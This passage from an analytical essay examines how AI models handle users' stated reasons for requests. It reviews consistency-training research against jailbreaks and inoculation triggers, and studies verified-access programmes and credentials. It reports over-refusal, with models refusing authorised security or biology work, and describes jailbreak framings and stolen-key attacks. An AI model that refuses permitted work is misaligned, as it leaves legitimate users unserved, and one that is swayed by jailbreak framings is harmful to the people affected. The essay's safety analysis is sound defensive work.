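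| GPT-OSS-20B, before | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, copied refusals | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, current answers | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The new method improves safety substantially and avoids the collapse of GPT-OSS-20B, but "minimal" understates the loss of capability. Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 points in following instructions. A model that follows instructions less well may also pay less attention to legitimate context, though the benchmark does not test that directly.

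Han and colleagues report that copied refusals caused significantly more over-refusal in GPT-OSS-20B than their own method did. They give no over-refusal rates for jailbreak training, so their results don't show how many honest users the near-perfect defence would turn away.

### Removing the triggers that inoculation leaves

Inoculation prompting leaves a contextual trigger in the model, since restoring the training instruction can bring back the unwanted behaviour. The case for consistency is much simpler here, because a developer never wants that instruction to produce bad advice in a deployed model.

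*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) tested this repair on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on harmful advice under an inoculation instruction. For the models trained on advice about extreme sports, the share of misaligned answers was close to zero without the instruction and between 28.9% and 40.4% with it. The researchers then collected 200 answers that each model gave without the instruction and trained the model to give the same answers when the instruction came before the prompts.

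One pass through this data cut misalignment under the instruction by 96% to 100%. An equal amount of training on ordinary tasks reduced it only partly, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The method needed very little data, as did correcting self-jailbreaking with 50 safety examples.

The repair also worked on wording the models had not seen in this training. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other system prompts, including paraphrases of the instruction and personas that hinted at the behaviour without naming it. For the extreme sports models, no paraphrase or indirect prompt produced more than 3% misaligned answers on average. For models trained on medical and financial advice, the averages stayed at or below 4% and 2% respectively, except under the strongest general prompt, which told the model to be malicious.

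The developer in this experiment knew the trigger because they wrote it. The models trained on poisoned fish recipes became misaligned when a question had a maritime theme, a trigger that nobody had written down. Consistency training could remove such a trigger only if someone found it first or happened to include a similar framing.

### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training copies whatever the model does without the framing, including its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model already refused. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, whose answers could be bad even without the framing.

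Output and activation training each reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 percentage points. But in models that already tended to endorse users' wrong answers, activation training raised that tendency by 18.8 points on average. Output training raised it by 10 points, but the direction varied enough between runs that this could be due to chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that change easily with the prompt and strengthens those that are stable across prompts.

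They also found that average compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. It rose in 489 of 494 runs. Most of these runs used other consistency methods, such as training a model on its own revised answers, so the figure is weak evidence about training on jailbreak pairs. Developers should still repeat their safety tests after any consistency training.

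### When context should change the answer

Suppose the plain question is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the framed version is "I teach maths and I'm certain that 91 is prime. Is it?" The answer to both is no, because 91 is 7 × 13. If the teacher's confidence lowers the model's probability of answering correctly to 60%, the output loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. Training reduces the loss by making the correct answer more likely, as the developer wants.

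Now suppose the plain request is for a birthday cake recipe, and the framed version adds that the cake is for a friend with a nut allergy. The model answers the plain request with a coffee and walnut cake. Because of the allergy, it gives that recipe only 1% of the time for the framed request, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. This is nine times the loss in the maths example, although here the model was right to change its answer. Training reduces the loss by making the model more likely to give the walnut cake recipe for the framed request.

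The training objective doesn't distinguish context that should change the answer from context that shouldn't. The developer has to do that when choosing the pairs, which is not always easy. In one of Africa and Mani's pairs, a user asks whether to do anything with a small emergency fund, and the framed version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. That should probably not change the advice about an emergency fund, but a good adviser would want to know it if the user were asking about spare savings.

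Irpan and colleagues' filter selects requests that a model refuses when they are asked plainly but answers when they are framed differently. For most HarmBench requests, answering the framed version is a mistake, because hardly any reason would justify an answer. If a developer applied the same filter to medical questions, it would also select cases where the model had rightly made an exception for a nurse, and training would remove that exception. Consistency training is therefore much better suited to rules like Anthropic's hard constraints, where a reason should make no difference, than to norms with exceptions.

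Fiction falls between these cases. In one example that Han and colleagues present as a success, a user asked for a film scene in which a scammer talks a victim into giving up personal details, and the trained Qwen3-8B refused and encouraged the user to focus on something positive. A script that would work on real victims deserves caution, but a scene can portray a scam without including one, and the model did not offer to help write such a scene.

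*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the method doesn't teach this judgement. It compared four kinds of consistency training on multiple-choice questions with a cue suggesting an answer. All four made the models follow the cue less, whether it was right or wrong, and none taught them when to trust it. The experiment used only two small models and one type of training cue, so models could respond differently to stated reasons, though there is nothing in the training objective to suggest they would.

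Gautam and colleagues found similarly broad suppression of personas. When given up to 32 biographical facts about a person, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model often answered as that person. Output training that used only facts about Hitler stopped the model from adopting any of 44 personas, including 20 benign ones such as Marie Curie and Mozart. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same effect. The model still answered ethical questions well, but a teacher who supplied facts about Curie so that pupils could talk to a simulated Curie would presumably get the ordinary assistant instead.

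### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two prompts that differ only in the fact that matters and have different target answers. For the cake, one friend is allergic to nuts and the other loves them. Let p be the probability that the model suggests the walnut cake, and assume that the only other option is one without nuts. A model that ignores the difference between the friends has the same p for both prompts, so its total loss is:

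L = −ln p − ln(1 − p)

This loss cannot fall below about 1.39, its value when p is 0.5. A model that takes account of the allergy can bring the loss close to zero by suggesting the walnut cake to the friend without the allergy and the other cake to the friend with it. It cannot tell the prompts apart by features they share, such as the birthday or the word "nuts".

To train a model on the reasons users state, a contrasting pair of requests could come from two nurses who ask about the same dose, only one of whom stands to inherit from her patient. Consistency training could complement this pair by teaching the model to ignore how each nurse words her message.

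There is good evidence that contrast pairs help models distinguish between requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, where one prompt asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced wrongful refusals of similar harmless prompts from outside the training distribution, while the refusal rate stayed high for prompts the model was meant to refuse. But the pairs vary the task rather than the user's reason for asking, so they do not show that a model can learn which reasons fit a request.

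Another experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that models can be taught to attend to context without anyone writing the answers for them. They gave the frozen copy a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The model being trained saw only the request, in this case a parent asking for a snack recipe for a 20-month-old. It learned to mention such hazards more often, including in subjects that the training had not covered. On harmless prompts from the same subjects, two of the three models did at least as well as before, while Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

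So the same objective can make a model more or less sensitive to a detail, depending on what is in the frozen copy's prompt. Although it wasn't tested in these experiments, a developer could give the copy a note explaining whether a user's reason fits the request, and train the model to reach the same judgement without the note.

### New kinds of framing

The adaptive attacks are the best evidence that consistency training can help models resist framings that were not in their training data. The attacker wrote new prompts for requests outside the training set and learned from the defended model's replies. But it started from examples of the same role-play and scenario attacks that the models had trained on, so the test covered new versions of those attacks better than other types of attack.

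When Gautam and colleagues applied output training to jailbreaks, however, it made almost no difference on three held-out sets. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 35% to 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% in the same model. The two teams used different jailbreaks and training settings, and Irpan and colleagues' test included some jailbreaks the models had already seen, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

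A version that matched the model's attention patterns, meaning which earlier words the model draws on at each point, reduced the average attack success rate on ClearHarm to 27%. But it raised the rate for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training, from 6% to 27%.

The effect of training can also depend on where the framing appears in a message. Gautam and colleagues used output training to make a Gemma model respond calmly when users repeatedly rejected its answers, then tested it with facts about people such as Hitler. The training raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. In the multiple-choice experiment, too, the training worked mostly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in the training examples. If the same is true of stated reasons,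 a model that has learned to disregard a false claim at the start of a message could still accept it at the end.

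## What an unverified reason is worth and what verification adds

Consistency training suits cases where a stated reason should not affect the model's response. But when someone asks about a toxic dose and says she is a nurse, her reason should carry some weight, and how much depends on who else gives the same reason.

### The odds behind a stated reason

Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about the toxic dose wants to hurt someone. This number and the others in the example are invented. Honest askers then outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1 before anyone gives a reason. A reason changes those odds according to how often each group gives it:

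odds after = odds before × (share of honest askers who give it) / (share of malicious askers who give it)

If 40% of honest askers and 10% of malicious ones mention clinical work, the odds that someone who mentions it is honest are 999 × 0.4 / 0.1, or 3,996 to 1. The unverified claim quadruples the odds because most malicious askers haven't thought of making it. Once 90% of malicious askers have learned to make it, the odds fall to 444 to 1, which is worse than the 999 to 1 when nobody gives a reason.

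| What the model knows about the asker | Honest askers it fits | Malicious askers it fits | Odds of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 100% | 999 to 1 |
| Gave the reason, before liars learn it | 40% | 10% | 3,996 to 1 |
| Gave the reason, after liars learn it | 40% | 90% | 444 to 1 |
| Passed a check outside the conversation | 80% | 1% | 79,920 to 1 |

Once malicious askers learn to give false reasons, the people who give none are the safer group, with 5,994 harmless askers for every malicious one. A model that favoured people who give no reason wouldn't benefit for long, because malicious askers would then stop giving reasons.

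Attackers teach one another what to say, as the man on the Russian-language forum did when he recommended posing as a legitimate auditor. If attackers overuse a claim, a model has some reason to treat it with suspicion. This may partly justify the higher refusal rate of the cybersecurity models when they were told the user had authorisation. It is a weaker justification for the small models that became warier of people claiming to work for a supreme court, because criminals probably rarely make that claim.

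The check in the last row multiplies the odds by 80, but the final odds still depend on the starting odds. If half the people asking a question were malicious, the odds that someone who passed the check was not malicious would be only 80 to 1.

### Why good odds are sometimes not enough

A model should help if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Let b be the benefit to an honest asker of getting the answer, and d the harm a malicious asker does with it, both compared with what would happen if the model refused. Then the rule is:

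help if odds × b > d

If b is 1 and d is 600, the model should answer at odds of 999 to 1 and 3,996 to 1, but not at 444 to 1, so in this case whether the nurse gets her answer depends on the liars' habits. If b is still 1 but d is 10 million, as it might be for help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, even the odds of 79,920 to 1 after the check are too low by a factor of about 125. A developer who expects harm on that scale can reasonably write a rule with no exceptions.

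Freely available information lowers d, because a malicious asker who could easily find the answer elsewhere gains little from the model. If she would have found it 95% of the time anyway, the harm attributable to the model falls from 600 to 30, and the model can answer even at 444 to 1. Honest people can also search, so the benefit falls too, but often by less, as when the parent with the open bottle has only minutes to find an answer that a poisoner may have weeks to look up.

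The relevant question is whether the asker could get the information elsewhere in the form the model would supply. The chatbots in the GAO's tests supplied no new facts but saved weeks of work, and in such cases d includes the value of that work.

Nobody can fill in this formula precisely, because a developer sees how many people ask a question but usually not what they do afterwards. The formula is more useful for showing what kind of improvement a case needs. Better evidence about the asker may be enough for a moderately dangerous answer, but for a catastrophic one the developer has to reduce the harm the answer could do.

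### What a lie changes

If a model gives the dose to a woman who falsely said she was a nurse, much of the blame shifts to her, and a pharmacist deceived in the same way would have a good defence. But the lie doesn't reduce the harm to the victim, so a developer deciding how a model should answer thousands of such messages has to count the full harm in d.

Blame could still deter some lies if liars expected to face consequences, but in an anonymous conversation they mostly don't. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses what claims can convey when lying carries no penalty. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message can convey more information when their interests are closer.

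In their standard example, the sender knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be too high by an amount c. Each loses the square of the distance from their preferred guess. An exact report would not be believable, because the sender would always exaggerate. A vaguer one can be. The sender can credibly report whether the number lies below or above the boundary

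1/2 − 2c

At that boundary, the sender is equally happy with the guess from either report. With c = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and no finer report is credible. Once c reaches 0.25, the boundary disappears and the receiver should ignore what the sender says.

The nurse and the poisoner both want to know the dose. Any reason that gets it for the nurse will also get it for the poisoner, so in the long run a stated reason alone doesn't help the model tell them apart. But the model can take the parent's word when he asks for urgent advice about a child who may have swallowed tablets, because advice such as calling a poison line is useful mainly to someone telling the truth.

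People don't always behave like the players in this model. Many dislike lying, and some criminals openly state what they want, so unverified claims still have some value in practice. But that value depends on malicious users not learning to lie. Once they do, a developer has to make claims harder for liars to make than for honest people, for example by asking for proof.

### Verified access at Anthropic

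With verified access, the developer confirms who a user is outside the conversation, records the result on the account and relaxes the safeguards for that account. A false claim typed into the chat doesn't change that record.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, would go only to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later developed safeguards that let it offer the same capabilities more widely. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names now refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing security or biomedical work must apply for Mythos.

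The safeguards have little effect on general scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. They restrict security work much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, although Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* notes that everyone can still use these models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

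Since October 2026, the programme has had three tiers. All three include Mythos, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
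| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Depending on the applicant, accreditation, certified staff or a recent test report |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and a review conducted with the US government |

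An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the higher tiers, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually considers a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot insufficient. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews.

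Some things remain barred in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also bars any request with a stated malicious intent, though this mainly catches people who carelessly reveal it. Approval for security work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology.

### OpenAI's equivalent

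OpenAI had already started verifying security users when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. At the time, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but Red is for organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, security work and intended use, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

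Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies the safeguards, whereas OpenAI also varies the models. GPT-6 Sol refuses less for Blue users, but GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only for Red users, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI's approved users have to turn on the relaxed behaviour themselves, so they can continue routine work under the ordinary safeguards.

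Neither check shows whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to the test, which matters most in security testing. OpenAI limits approved users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Both companies still rely on the user's word that this permission exists. Verification would have made it harder for the spies of 2025 to pose as a security firm, but a genuine firm could still mislead the model about whose network it was entering.

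Once a company has verified who someone is, though, it can hold them responsible for lying. The clearest example is in biology, where OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. They must also give a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission, which tests whether the reason fits the person giving it. False information on the form is a material breach of contract, and the customer must cover third-party claims arising from use of the access in violation of the terms. Those penalties would worry a university far more than a foreign intelligence service.

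### Honest users who cannot get through

In the invented example, the check rejects 20% of honest askers, about 200 of the 999. If everyone took it, the odds that someone who failed was honest would be about 202 to 1, down from 999 to 1 before the check. Verification can therefore make honest people without the right papers look more suspicious than they did before. Developers can limit this effect by continuing to treat unverified users as ordinary members of the public, most of whom never apply for verification.

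Independent security researchers have the strongest complaint, because at both companies they can get the lower tier but not the higher one, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show Anthropic a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and recent evidence of client work. These requirements would deter a casual criminal from setting up a fake company, but a government willing to wait a year could meet them. They also exclude a talented researcher who started a business last month.

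In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify account holders. He points out that researchers under such a programme can no longer do offensive security research from an anonymous account. Some researchers have good reasons for anonymity, such as fear of legal threats from companies whose security flaws they report.

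An organisation can also fail verification for reasons unrelated to its honesty. The October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible risks to consider, but an honest hospital security team can do little about the legal environment in its country.

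In the life sciences, safeguards have also held back ordinary researchers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, at one stage in 2026 Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and biologists and chemists were limited to Opus models while the company set up an access programme. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some beneficial research. Wider verified access reduces these obstacles, but only for people whose institutions apply.

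### Stolen accounts and insiders

The odds after a check depend on how often the check fails. If 5% of malicious askers can get an approved account, instead of 1%, the odds in the example fall from 79,920:1 to 15,984:1. Replacing these invented rates with real ones would require knowing how many impostors get through, which neither company's programme description includes.

The people who get through may also be the most dangerous, since stealing an approved account takes some skill. Because approval unlocks more powerful help, the harm d rises along with the odds. A check good enough for malware analysis may therefore be too weak for tests of a power grid, which is a reason to have tiers.

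Attackers have already used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently requires multi-factor authentication and keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and will stop allowing long-lived keys. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses, which makes a stolen key harder to use from elsewhere.

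Verification does not stop a real nurse who wants to poison a patient. She is as likely to pass the check as her honest colleagues, so the two shares in the odds formula are equal and passing is no evidence of her intentions. Anthropic's higher tiers require organisations to attest that they carry out background checks. These may exclude someone with a record, but not someone who has just learned that she is in a patient's will. OpenAI's biology terms call for controls on insider risk, a named person to oversee them, and notice within 24 hours of any suspected misuse.

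*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that identity checks need to work together with monitoring, an idea it borrows from measures against money laundering. Identity checks alone can't detect a user who gradually turns to misuse, and monitoring alone can't establish who was responsible. The paper therefore proposes starting with verified researchers at accountable institutions, then screening the model's outputs and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training and biosafety review, so a developer could rely on that work instead of repeating it. But the developer would also inherit the institutions' mistakes, and this approach would do little for researchers without an institution.

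### Privacy and proof without documents

Monitoring requires someone to process or keep what users write. By default, Anthropic retains Mythos conversations for 30 days, and its security programme normally allows people to review what automated systems flag. In June 2026, after Anthropic introduced mandatory retention with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that data kept for safety monitoring might now become visible to the government. Attackers also have reason to steal these records, because a security team's conversations can contain a list of its own unpatched flaws.

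Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring would also run. This would reduce the number of copies, but users would still have to identify themselves to get approved. A privacy-preserving credential addresses this by letting someone prove a fact about themselves without showing the documents behind it.

Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, built a system that could certify something as loosely defined as expertise. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields data and code from the computer's operator. With the user's permission, the system logs into a source such as a bank or hospital portal and fetches records. A language model reads them under a fixed prompt and produces a conclusion, which the system signs as a credential. Whoever receives the credential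 can check the signature and see the prompt, the type of source and the conclusion, but not the records. The bank or hospital doesn't have to change anything or know about the system.

A nurse might use such a credential to prove to an AI company that she works on a ward, without revealing her name. The prototype handled live financial, health, email and code data, but the main security tests used a credential for product expertise based on Amazon purchases. Someone with a modest budget could raise their score noticeably through strategic purchases. A nursing register should be harder to manipulate than a shopping history, so a similar attack on it may cost much more.

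The hardware is another weakness. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access to the machine, because researchers have shown that such access can expose the key that proves the system is genuine. A credential forged through a compromised system would still look valid. The language model's provider could also train it to hide private details in its conclusions, although restricting the possible outputs greatly reduced how much the model could leak.

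Anonymity also removes some of the deterrent, because a developer can't sue a user it can't identify or report them to an employer. Existing methods can revoke a credential or limit how often its anonymous holder uses it, so a developer could cut off a misused credential without learning a name. That may be enough for the toxic dose question, but it is harder to accept for work on dangerous pathogens, where investigators would need to find the person.

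### Removing the knowledge

A developer can avoid having to judge users' reasons by making the model less able to cause harm, for example by removing dangerous material such as descriptions of cyberattacks from its training data. Giving a false reason won't get a user information that the model can't produce.

How well this works probably depends on the subject. Breaking into computer systems draws heavily on general programming and reasoning, which developers have good reason to keep, and a model with those abilities can probably work out much of what it was never taught. Removal may work better for specific facts that are hard to derive, though a model with a search tool could look some of them up.

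The method is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers, where the developer can't check identities, monitor use or withdraw access. Users can train away such a model's refusals, but restoring knowledge it never learned is harder. Removal also works equally well against liars, account thieves and malicious insiders.

But removal reduces b as well as d, and a credential cannot give honest experts back what they have lost. Verified access lets a developer give defenders the full model and the public a restricted version, whereas removal leaves defenders and attackers with the same weaker tool. Removing the toxic dose could also create a new danger, because a model that had never seen the figure might make one up, and a nurse might believe it.
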